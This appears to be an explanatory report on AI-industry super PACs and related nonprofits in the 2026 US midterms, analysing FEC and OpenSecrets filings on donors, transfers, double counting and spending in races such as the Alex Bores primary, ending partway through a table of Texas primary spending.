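# AI industry super PACs and campaign spending in the 2026 US midterms, as recorded by the FEC and OpenSecrets

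## What AI super PACs are and how their money is reported

AI super PACs are political committees that take large contributions, mostly from people and companies in the AI industry, and spend them on elections to shape AI regulation. Two networks stood out in the 2026 US midterms. Investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future in August 2025 to back candidates who favour light regulation and a single set of national rules. Two former members of Congress launched Public First in response within months to back candidates who want stronger safeguards. By the end of June 2026, the two networks had spent at least $44 million on 40 House and Senate candidates, according to the analysis of federal filings in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026).

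Most of what the public knows about this money comes from forms that the committees file with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that collects and publishes reports on money in federal elections. Because of the reporting rules, the forms answer some questions very well and others barely at all.

### What a super PAC may and may not do

A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, but it cannot give them money or coordinate with their campaigns, as SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) explains. Leading the Future therefore cannot donate to federal candidates, although early news stories said it would use "campaign donations". Super PACs date from July 2010, when the FEC told the Club for Growth that it could sponsor such a committee and accept unlimited contributions from individuals.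 The FEC also allowed unlimited corporate contributions, according to *FEC Permits Unlimited Contributions to Independent Expenditure-Only PACs* (2010), a note from Wiley Rein, the law firm whose attorneys argued for that reading.

Super PACs spend mostly on independent expenditures. The FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures* defines these as spending on communications that expressly urge the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate and are not coordinated with any candidate, campaign or party. There is no cap on the amount.

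A 501(c)(4) nonprofit is a "social welfare" organisation under the tax code and may do some political work. Unlike a super PAC, it generally does not have to name its donors, which is why critics call its election money "dark money". If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing lists the nonprofit as the donor but does not show who funded the nonprofit.

When such a nonprofit buys election advertising directly, it must report some of the spending. A group that is not a political committee must report independent expenditures once they reach $10,000 for an election, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*. A separate rule covers "electioneering communications", which are television or radio ads that mention a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election without telling anyone how to vote. The nonprofit must report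 these within 24 hours of airing, but it names only the donors who gave specifically for those ads, according to Citation Needed's *Frequently asked questions*. Neither rule covers an ad about AI policy that names no candidate.

### Which reports come when

Super PACs report on two schedules. The slower one is for periodic reports, which list receipts (donor, employer, amount, date) and disbursements. Committees filing quarterly had to report by 15 April, 15 July and 15 October 2026, according to JD Supra's *Compliance Reminder*, and to file a pre-election report if they had spent on a race and not yet reported the activity. Every PAC then had to file another report by 3 December, according to the FEC's *Post-General Report notice for PACs and parties (2026)*. The year-end report, covering 24 November to 31 December, is due on 31 January 2027, according to the FEC calendar. Under the quarterly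 schedule, a donation received in early July can go undisclosed until mid-October, when most primaries are over.

PACs must report independent expenditures much faster. Up to the 20th day before an election, a PAC whose spending on that election reaches $10,000 must get a report to the FEC within 48 hours of the ad's appearance, and must file again for each further $10,000. Each report must include the payee, amount, date, purpose, and the candidate the PAC supports or opposes, according to the FEC's *48-hour reports*. Closer to the election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, according to an archived FEC page.

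A PAC must list each independent expenditure again in its next regular report, so adding the notices to the regular reports counts the same advertisement twice. Spending is also disclosed within days, while receipts take weeks or months, so a committee can appear to have spent money it never had. Transfers between committees can widen this gap. In December 2026, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* page showed American Mission, one of that network's affiliates, with $250,000 raised and $16.3 million spent. The $250,000 evidently leaves out money from the parent committee, since Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) lists two transfers of $5 million each to American Mission by late February. Adding those transfers to the network's total receipts would count the money twice, because the parent had already reported the original gifts.

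The filings are also self-reported. A treasurer certifies, under penalty of perjury, that an expenditure was independent, and the FEC is responsible for checking that certification. Enforcement action requires four commissioners' votes, but in early December 2026 the FEC home page listed only two commissioners, both Democrats, and vacant seats. The agency still receives and publishes reports, but the public currently has little beyond the treasurer's word that an expenditure was independent.

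### How trackers turn filings into an "AI" total

FEC forms don't record whether a committee is concerned with AI, so someone else has to classify it. News reports most often rely on OpenSecrets, a Washington nonprofit that publishes data on campaign finance and lobbying. It took its present form in 2021, when the Center for Responsive Politics merged with the National Institute on Money in Politics.

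OpenSecrets starts with the donor records in FEC filings, which list the donor's name, address, and employer or occupation, and the amount and date of the contribution. According to a University of Maryland description of the OpenSecrets data, it then assigns each contributor an industry or interest-group code, looking first at the donor's employer and using generic labels such as "Liberal" selectively. A company's total includes contributions from people associated with it and money given through its PAC. The Journalist's Resource reports that the scheme has 13 sectors, 100 industries and more than 400 categories. *Lobbying Expenditures and Campaign Contributions by the Pharmaceutical and Health Product Industry* notes that OpenSecrets' predecessors modelled their categories on the federal government's standard industrial classification.

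Classifying contributions by the donor's employer works well for drug makers but less well for AI. OpenSecrets puts each organisation in a single category in its lobbying data, according to *Mapping the Lobbying Footprint of Harmful Industries*. If it does the same for contributions, a venture capital firm with stakes in AI, crypto and many other industries also gets only one category. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, among the largest donors to Leading the Future, list such a firm as their employer, so their gifts would look like finance money if classified by employer alone.

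Outside spending needs a separate tally because the money isn't given to candidates, and a count of contributions can miss most of what a group spends. In 2016, for example, the National Rifle Association spent about $1 million on candidates' campaigns and almost $53 million on outside spending, according to OpenSecrets figures cited by The Journalist's Resource. A tally of outside spending for AI depends on someone's judgment of which committees are AI-focused.

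Press reports cite both super PAC spending and industry contributions. WYSU (2026), in a story updated on 14 July, cited OpenSecrets data showing that AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races. Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms* reported that AI-sector entities gave $83 million to federal campaigns in 2025, attributing the figure to FEC and OpenSecrets data. Some of the contributions probably paid for some of the spending, so adding the two figures would probably count some money twice.

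Two smaller trackers use other definitions of AI industry money. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, runs Tech Influence Watch, which began in 2024 as Follow the Crypto. She defines the industry broadly, including companies that build or deploy AI models, data-centre infrastructure, the funds that substantially back them, and general technology firms such as Google and Oracle. She counts money going to AI-aligned committees and, separately, money from people with major AI interests, even when it goes to an ordinary party committee. She writes in the site's Citation Needed FAQ, "I make judgment calls here."

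Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, keeps a curated list of PACs with known ties to the industry, according to its *About This Tracker*. Its editors draw the list from filings, news reports and corporate disclosures, and group PACs that share funding. The tracker's software checks for new filings every six hours and replaces any that a committee has amended. It also matches individual donors to AI companies by the employer they listed, so it misses anyone who wrote "self-employed".

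White's tracker covers only federal elections, because each state runs its own disclosure system and she cannot reconcile all fifty. It therefore misses large amounts of spending on state politics, such as the $45 million Meta put into the American Technology Excellence Project to fight state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

### The Fairshake model

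Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, the super PAC network that the cryptocurrency industry funded for the 2024 elections. Fairshake combined a very large central fund with separate affiliates for Democratic and Republican races, which let the same donors support candidates in both parties. CNBC puts Fairshake's 2024 spending at $200 million, while White's *Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* puts the crypto industry's spending on those elections at more than $130 million. One figure may count money raised and the other money spent.

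The fund rewarded allies and campaigned against critics. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million...*, it spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost, and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto sceptic. Its advertisements mostly did not mention cryptocurrency. Similarly, the AI super PACs' advertisements discuss public safety and the cost of living but do not mention AI, according to Gadget Review.

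The spending only has to give voters a reason to like or dislike a candidate. The lesson about crypto or AI is meant for other politicians, who know who paid. White made this argument about the AI groups to the New York Times. It is hard to say whether Fairshake's money decided the Porter or Brown race, but legislators can be nervous about such spending without proof that it did. After the election, Congress passed a major bill on stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar, and CNBC treats the law as a return on the spending.

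### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is linked to Fairshake by personnel as well as structure. Josh Vlasto, a former aide to Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo, is a Fairshake spokesman and co-leads Leading the Future. His co-leader is Zac Moffatt, a former digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign who now runs the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory. They launched the group with more than $100 million in commitments, chiefly from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

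In their launch release, reproduced in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), they promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain the lead in AI, and the people who support those policies. They named New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as the first states. Super PACs would make independent expenditures in primaries and general elections, while 501(c)(4) groups would write policy, score legislators and organise supporters. The nonprofit arm, Build American AI, followed in October 2025 with plans to spend millions on issue ads favouring federal over state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

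### Public First

Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, and Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded Public First explicitly as a counterweight. In *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, danieleth quotes Stewart's stated aim at the launch, "meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created", and Carson on risks to children, jobs, national security and humanity.

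A more exact programme comes from the network's best-known donor. Anthropic (2026), the AI company behind the Claude models, listed four priorities when it announced a $20 million gift in February:

- transparency about how the leading AI companies manage risk;
- a strong federal framework, with no override of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards;
- export controls on AI chips;
- targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

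Citation Needed's *Networks* reports that critics suspect Anthropic of buying rules that would suit its own business. The company replies that such rules would bring more scrutiny to firms like itself, and that transparency requirements should exempt smaller developers. Both can be true, because a large company may sincerely want a rule that it can afford to follow but a new rival could not.

In a release quoted in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), Carson said the network's money is meant to assure politicians that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". The network offers them protection against Fairshake-style attack spending, using a structure similar to Fairshake's.

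| Group | Network | Legal form | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Leading the Future | Super PAC | Lead committee, funds the affiliates |
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Super PAC | Democratic races |
| American Mission | Leading the Future | Super PAC | Republican races |
| Building the Future | Leading the Future | Super PAC | Candidates who favour data centres; ads from mid-October 2026 |
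| Build American AI | Leading the Future | 501(c)(4) | Issue advertising and organising |
| Public First Action | Public First | 501(c)(4) | Parent organisation |
| Public First | Public First | Super PAC | Both parties |
| Jobs and Democracy | Public First | Super PAC | Democratic races |
| Defending Our Values | Public First | Super PAC | Republican races |

The networks have similar structures except for their lead organisations, which matter most for disclosure. Leading the Future is led by a super PAC, which must name its donors, while Public First is led by a nonprofit, which doesn't have to. The money behind Public First, which campaigns for transparency from AI companies, is therefore harder to trace through FEC records, though Leading the Future also has undisclosed money in Build American AI.

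### Preemption, the policy at stake

Preemption here means a federal law overriding state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had supported. The Senate removed the moratorium after opposition from both parties. Congressional Republicans tried again on 20 November 2025, this time aiming to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. That attempt, described in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025), also failed.

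Leading the Future says it wants a national framework in place of a "patchwork" of state rules. NOTUS calls the phrase an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws. Vlasto rejects that reading and told CNBC that the group supports New York's AI law, the RAISE Act. The group supports the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul had pressed legislators to soften by reducing reporting duties and penalties. It spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who had championed the tougher draft.

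Carson does not oppose preemption in principle. He told CNBC that it is "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produces a comprehensive federal approach. Both groups also favour protections for children online. Their dispute is mostly about how much federal regulation Congress must enact before states lose the power to write their own, so "pro-AI" and "anti-AI" are poor labels. Public First demands stronger safeguards first, while Vlasto's call for a "broad, national, consistent framework" sets no minimum.

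Congress is divided in the same way. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise says overriding state laws will be the foundation of any Republican bill. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sees opposition in both parties to "preempting with nothing". He points to a children's online safety bill that many Democrats backed because it set a federal minimum and let states go further, which full preemption would not allow. In July, CNBC judged AI legislation unlikely to pass in 2026, which would leave the question to the Congress elected in November.

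## Who paid: what the donor records show

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a married couple, Greg and Anna Brockman, gave about 99 percent of the money that the Leading the Future network's federal super PACs reported from outside donors. Public First's super PACs reported more individual donors, but more than four-fifths of their outside money came from a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors.

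### Leading the Future's donors

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers 15 August to 31 December 2025, lists four contributions and no other income except bank interest. The table also includes the gifts to the two affiliates and the money that arrived in early 2026.

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |
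| 22 August 2025 | Perplex AI | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| 12 September 2025 | Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| 12 September 2025 | Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| 21 October 2025 | Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel | Think Big | $500,000 |
| Late 2025 | Lonsdale Enterprises (Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of Palantir) | American Mission | $250,000 |
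| 11 February 2026 | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million |

The filing lists the first of these gifts as $25 million from A16Z Capital Management, and on the next page lists Andreessen and Horowitz at $12.5 million each. The two later entries are "partnership attributions", which assign the firm's gift to its partners and add nothing to the total. Adding up every line would give $75.1 million in contributions for 2025 instead of the correct $50.1 million. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, was describing the firm's $25 million when it reported that the two men "each personally gave $12.5 million".

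Leading the Future took in another $25.2 million between January and March, according to its *FEC Form 3X* (2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* attributes $25 million of that to Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each by 31 March, according to Transformer. Citation Needed lists no donor to the network after February 2026.

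Altogether, outside donors gave the three committees $75.85 million, and everyone other than Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $850,000 of it.

The $100,000 from Perplex AI is tiny by comparison but raises a legal question. Perplexity, the AI search company behind it, is a government contractor, and contractors may not spend money on federal elections, but the gift came through a technically separate entity, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

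### Why $125 million became $50 million

In January 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliated groups had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash. The super PAC's own filing, released around the same time, showed $50.3 million raised. NOTUS reported both figures, which can both be accurate because they cover different groups and possibly different kinds of money.

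Including the affiliates, Conway's and Lonsdale's gifts bring the total for the three super PACs to about $51.1 million. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) gives a similar total, $50.8 million, and puts their combined cash at $49.6 million. About $74 million of the announced total and about $20 million of the announced cash do not appear in the FEC reports.

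Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, probably held the missing cash. That leaves about $54 million that the network said it had raised but did not have on hand. Either the nonprofit had already spent this money, within months of its launch, or donors had pledged it but not yet paid.

At least some of the announced money appears to have been pledged but not yet received. The network launched in August with more than $100 million in "commitments", and Andreessen Horowitz's founders gave a second $25 million in February. By April the network's announced total was "more than $140 million", about $15 million above January's figure, but the lead committee alone had taken in $25 million of new money. If the January total had included only money already received, the April total should have been at least $150 million. The January announcement therefore probably already included part of the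 February gifts. The filings are not enough to determine how the remainder divides between pledges and gifts to the nonprofit.

Leading the Future's support for the nonprofit Build American AI explains almost none of the gap. NOTUS's wording suggests that the nonprofit received $5 million from the super PAC, like the two affiliates, but the filing lists a single donation of $500,000, on 9 October 2025.

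### Transfers and double counting

Leading the Future sent $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission on 15 December 2025. Think Big reported $5.5 million in receipts for the year, and American Mission reported $5.25 million. Adding those to Leading the Future's $50.3 million gives about $61 million, but that total counts the $10 million in transfers twice.

Official data make it easy to count transfers between super PACs twice, because the FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2026) lists each super PAC's total receipts on its own line and has no column for transfers. Citation Needed appears to have counted one $5 million transfer twice, since its combined total for the network, $80.8 million, includes all $5.5 million of Think Big's early receipts.

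The risk of double-counting grew during 2026. Leading the Future sent each affiliate another $5 million in February and $10 million more in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows that $24.5 million of the $25.03 million Think Big had raised by 14 October came from its parent. American Mission had received at least $20 million by then, so adding the committees' receipts together would have overstated the network's fundraising by at least $44.5 million. Another $3 million went to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee.

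The Public First network's total also double-counts transfers, though on a smaller scale. Its three super PACs had reported about $34.1 million in receipts by 30 September, but $4.35 million of that came from the Public First super PAC's transfers to the other two. The three therefore raised about $29.7 million from other sources.

### Public First's named donors

Most of the large individual donors to Public First's super PACs work at AI companies, and most of those work at Anthropic. The amounts below come from Transformer's *Public First*, *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC* (all 2026), and combine gifts to all three committees up to 30 September 2026.

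| Donor | Employer in the filings | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $1,004,900 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1,000,000 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $600,000 |
| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 |
| Todor Markov | Meta Superintelligence Labs | $100,000 |
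| Girish Sastry | Self-employed | $75,000 |

Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, Leike leads its alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and Cohen is an AI policy researcher at Berkeley. Anthropic's staff gave about $3.4 million in all. Transformer links several early donors to the AI safety community around San Francisco and to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Cohen told Transformer that "the OpenAI/a16z [Andreessen Horowitz] PAC motivated me in particular".

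The dates suggest that much of this money was meant to help Alex Bores in his New York primary in late June. Lofgren, Leike, Joseph and Kravec gave Public First $2.15 million between 8 and 11 June, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. On 12 June, Public First transferred $2 million to Jobs and Democracy, which was spending heavily to support Bores. Voters could not look up these donors before the primary because the super PAC didn't have to report them until July. Amodei had given on 4 May, but *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported his gift on 16 July, after Bores had lost.

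### Anthropic's money and its terms

Anthropic itself has given to the nonprofit, Public First Action, but to none of the super PACs. In February, it gave $20 million on the condition that the group not use the money to "influence federal elections". The group can still spend it on things like polling and educational events.

Even with the condition, Anthropic's gift could indirectly help fund super PACs. If it covers a nonprofit's staff and policy work, money from other donors that would have paid for those things can go to super PACs instead. The filings show no sign that Public First Action broke the condition, but outsiders can't check how it kept the money separate because it doesn't publish those accounts.

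Anthropic probably gave the nonprofit a second $20 million in July. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, writes that the company gave it "millions of dollars" and links to a Reuters story of 22 July about a $20 million donation to a group that supports AI regulation. The story most likely describes a new donation rather than the February one, because on 30 June Axios cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that Anthropic had given nothing beyond its first $20 million. A second gift would bring the company's total to $40 million, though Citation Needed's page on the network still shows $20 million. Sledge says that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, but he cites the company's announcement of the first gift, so it is less certain that the same terms cover the second.

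Citation Needed also describes the network as "funded chiefly by" Anthropic, but the available figures don't support this. Public First Action said in June that it had raised $80 million, and Anthropic had given a quarter of that by then. If the July gift was in addition to that total, the company's share would be at most 40 percent. Anthropic is the largest known donor, but nobody outside the organisation can say whether an undisclosed donor has given more.

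### Donors the records don't name

Transformer calculated in April that Public First Action had given its super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors who remain anonymous. Anthropic was the nonprofit's only known donor, and its money could not go to elections, so other donors must have supplied the money that went to the super PACs.

By 30 September, Public First Action had sent about $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First, a total of $24.3 million in election money. If the nonprofit kept to Anthropic's terms, none of that money came from Anthropic.

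Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesman for Public First Action, told ABC News that the group "doesn't disclose its donors" but that the super PACs would name theirs in their reports (*The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Those reports mostly list Public First Action as the donor, so they reveal little about where the money originated. Cohen gave Transformer a better defence, saying that funding a super PAC through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard". Transformer agrees that the practice is common in Washington but finds it ironic in a group that campaigns for transparency. It also concedes that secrecy about AI models and secrecy about donors carry different dangers, and that Public First Action set out to address the first.

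Leading the Future's super PACs name the people who pay for their advertisements. Its undisclosed money is in Build American AI, which received $500,000 from its parent and, Transformer thinks, "almost certainly" has other donors. When Transformer compared the two networks, Build American AI had not passed any money to super PACs and was not Leading the Future's main tool for influencing elections. So Leading the Future was the more open of the two about election money, though its undisclosed total may be just as large. The gap between its announced and filed totals was still about $64 million in April. Subtracting Anthropic's first gift and individuals' direct donations to super PACs from Public First Action's $80 million leaves $55 million to $60 million from unnamed donors.

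A third group, Innovation Council Action, discloses even less. It is a nonprofit that supports President Trump's AI agenda, led by longtime Trump adviser Taylor Budowich and backed by White House adviser David Sacks. Leading the Future had left an opening for such a group by supporting Democrats as well as Republicans, according to Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* In late March, Innovation Council Action announced that it would spend at least $100 million. It doesn't name its donors, and it doesn't have to publish its total income or spending until it files an annual report with the tax authorities. The $100 million is a plan, so it shouldn't be added to the money other groups have reported.

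A donor's listed employer did not necessarily pay for the donation. Greg Brockman's filing lists OpenAI because the form requires an employer, but he gives in a "personal capacity", and OpenAI says that it is staying out of the midterms. Anna Brockman's entry lists no employer, only a note that the committee had requested the information. Software that matches donors to companies by employer would therefore connect only half of the couple's $25 million to OpenAI. Citation Needed credits the full $25 million to an AI company, evidently OpenAI. That overstates what the record proves, although readers who want to know whose interests the money serves may find it more useful. The same caution applies to Amodei and his colleagues, whose $3.4 million was their own money and was not subject to the condition on Anthropic's gift.

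### Gifts outside the two networks

The Brockmans gave as much to MAGA Inc., President Trump's main super PAC, as to Leading the Future. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reports that they gave MAGA Inc. $25 million in September 2025, the same month as their gift to Leading the Future. The gift should appear in MAGA Inc.'s report for the second half of 2025. MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed on 3 December, covers only 15 October to 23 November 2026. However, it gives a balance of $304.4 million at the start of the year, which is close to the Brennan Center's figure of $305 million.

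The Brockmans' $25 million gift was about 8 percent of that balance. MAGA Inc., which has no particular focus on AI, took in another $170.3 million during 2026, making it far larger than either AI network. Totals for "AI money" vary so much partly because the couple's gift belongs in a tally of political giving by AI executives but not in one of AI super PACs.

AI companies and executives also helped pay for Trump's second inauguration. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says the industry joined other interests in giving "millions of dollars" after Trump dropped the usual limits on such donations. This money paid for festivities rather than a campaign, and it does not appear in the super PACs' filings because inaugural committees report their donors to the FEC separately.

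Campaign Legal Center, which favours tighter limits on political money, also estimates that a small group of AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. Traceable gifts to the two networks total about $118 million, including Anthropic's probable second $20 million. Either the rest went to other groups or the estimate includes money that nobody has itemised.

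### Cash on hand

Leading the Future's network still had $34 million in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. Most of that money was evidently in the lead committee, which had $31.5 million at the end of June. Think Big had $1.94 million on 14 October. Public First's three super PACs had a combined $1.78 million on 30 September.

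These balances greatly understate Public First's funds because they omit its nonprofit, Public First Action. The nonprofit had more than $50 million in cash in April, according to Brad Carson, one of its leaders, and could give its super PACs more money whenever they needed it.

The balances also leave out the last weeks of the campaign, which are covered by reports due on 3 December. Building the Future, Leading the Future's newest committee, began spending in those weeks. At the start of December, Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026) showed $2.51 million in spending on a South Carolina Senate race and no receipts. According to Citation Needed, the committee has the same core backers as the rest of the network, so the money probably came from Leading the Future. Voters had no donor record to consult while the advertisements were running.

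## Where the money went: what the spending reports show

AI-focused super PACs had reported spending $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by election day, 3 November 2026, according to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). Most of it went to primaries, including about a third to one primary in Manhattan, where one of the two main networks supported Alex Bores, a state legislator, and the other opposed him.

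### Totals by stage, network and party

Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the primaries and $8.5 million on the general election by late October, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Leading the Future spent $7.4 million of the general-election total, and Public First spent $1.1 million. Leading the Future's general-election spending eventually reached about $10 million, according to WIRED reporting cited in Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

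Public First's figure is much lower than what the group had promised. In July it announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). Some of that money may have gone to primaries or to issue advertising that FEC reports don't cover, or the group may never have spent it.

Think Big had spent $18.1 million, the most of any AI committee, when White listed the leading committees in *Tech Influence Watch* in October. Jobs and Democracy had spent $15.5 million and American Mission $13.8 million.

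White counts $50.2 million in spending that helped Democrats and $28.8 million that helped Republicans. The gap comes mostly from the Bores race, where AI groups spent about $27 million for and against him, so it doesn't necessarily show a preference for Democrats. White sorts spending by the party it helps, and counts an attack on one Democrat in a primary as help for the other Democrats. Without the Bores race, the Democratic total would be about $23 million, less than the Republican one.

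Nearly all the Republican money paid for positive messages, and only $838,000 went to attacks on Republicans' opponents. On the Democratic side, $14.5 million went to attacks, more than half of it against Bores.

### Why published totals differ

News reports gave many different totals during 2026, and most of them can be right at once.

| Date | Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
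| June | ArcaMax | More than $37 million | The two main networks |
| Late June | OpenSecrets | $43.3 million | AI-focused super PACs, congressional races |
| Mid-August | Tech Influence Watch | $55.5 million | AI-focused PACs, federal races |
| 26 October | The Intercept | $59.2 million | The two main networks |
| 3 November | Tech Influence Watch | $79 million | AI-focused super PACs, 68 congressional seats |

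The June total and the OpenSecrets figure differ partly because they date from different times. The June total comes from a syndicated story on ArcaMax, published before the New York primary on 23 June. The OpenSecrets figure appears in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), which is dated July but reports that the primary took place "on Tuesday", so the figure is probably about three weeks older than the story's date.

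The totals also cover different committees. OpenSecrets attributed $23.5 million to Leading the Future and $16.6 million to Public First, which leaves $3.2 million for other groups. You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, had spent a similar amount, $3.3 million, on Bores, so OpenSecrets probably counted it as an AI committee. The much larger gap between The Intercept's total and White's, about $20 million, reflects a final week of spending and White's inclusion of smaller groups, such as the conservative Alliance for a Better Future and Guardrails Alliance, which wants tougher AI rules.

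Totals for federal or congressional races leave out state contests. Jenkins reports that state contests had drawn more than $20 million in AI money by August, mostly from Meta and Google.

Sources can also differ on the total for a single candidate. In *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, Sataua (2026) calculated from FEC filings that Defending Our Values spent $274,485 supporting Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, while OpenSecrets listed $262,625. For Representative Jared Moskowitz of Florida, she calculated $259,574 from Think Big, while CNBC reported $310,000. The total for the South Carolina Senate race in White's own tracker rose within hours, from nearly $4.1 million in White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) on the morning after the election to $4.8 million when Sataua used the tracker before noon. Late filings may explain the change.

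Confusing different stages of the same money is a bigger mistake. In October, White's tracker showed $526.6 million in contributions from the crypto and AI industries, $352.2 million held by their committees and $182.6 million spent on federal elections. According to the site, these figures should not be added together.

### The fight over Alex Bores

New York's 12th district covers the middle of Manhattan and reliably elects Democrats, so the Democratic primary effectively decides who represents it. Bores, a 35-year-old state assemblyman, entered the race in October 2025 after Representative Jerry Nadler decided to retire. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards.

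Leading the Future made him its main target. In the network's first reported spending against him, Think Big spent $118,350, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. The network's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, said his legislation would "handcuff" the country's ability to lead on AI jobs and innovation. By June, the network had spent more than $8.1 million against him.

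The early attack ads were about AI. One warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", WYSU reports. Other ads were about immigration. Bores had worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company that has supplied the federal immigration agency ICE, and Think Big accused him of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations", according to *The Influence Machine*. The newsletter notes that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale had helped fund the network behind this attack. His recorded gift went to the Republican affiliate, American Mission, not to Think Big.

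Bores's supporters spent more than his opponents. Three AI-focused committees spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to Tech Influence Watch figures cited in Jenkins. Jobs and Democracy spent $13 million and Guardrails Alliance $285,000. The remaining amount, more than $5 million, most likely came from You Can Push Back, although WYSU reported that the group spent $3.3 million.

Sledge counts only the two main networks' spending for and against Bores, which totals $21.3 million. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.1 million leaves about $13.2 million for Public First, in line with Tech Influence Watch's figure. Sataua puts Public First's spending at about $15 million. She also reports that outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million, the most in any House primary of the cycle, so AI groups accounted for roughly two-thirds of the outside money.

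On 23 June, Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, and ahead of Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family. Leading the Future had stopped its main target without gaining an ally. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. The industry groups had not targeted him in the same way.

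Bores argued that the attacks had backfired. "They set out to make people afraid to stand up to them," he said on election night, adding that voters had shown they were ready to push back. He later told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning.

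Calvin favours AI safety laws, and the polls don't show which side's money caused the rise. Public First and its allies spent more than twice as much promoting Bores as Leading the Future spent attacking him, so their advertising could also have made him better known. When Axios asked, Vlasto didn't claim credit for the defeat and said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

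### Texas, North Carolina and Illinois

Spending in the earliest primaries was much smaller, and the two networks mostly backed candidates in different districts. In Texas, at least seven congressional candidates had received more than $2.8 million by mid-March, according to The Texas Tribune.

| Candidate | Party | Spender | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober | Republican | American Mission | $747,000 |
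| Tom Sell | Republican | American Mission | $579,000 |
| Jessica Steinmann | Republican | American Mission | $511,000 |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Defending Our Values | $480,000 |
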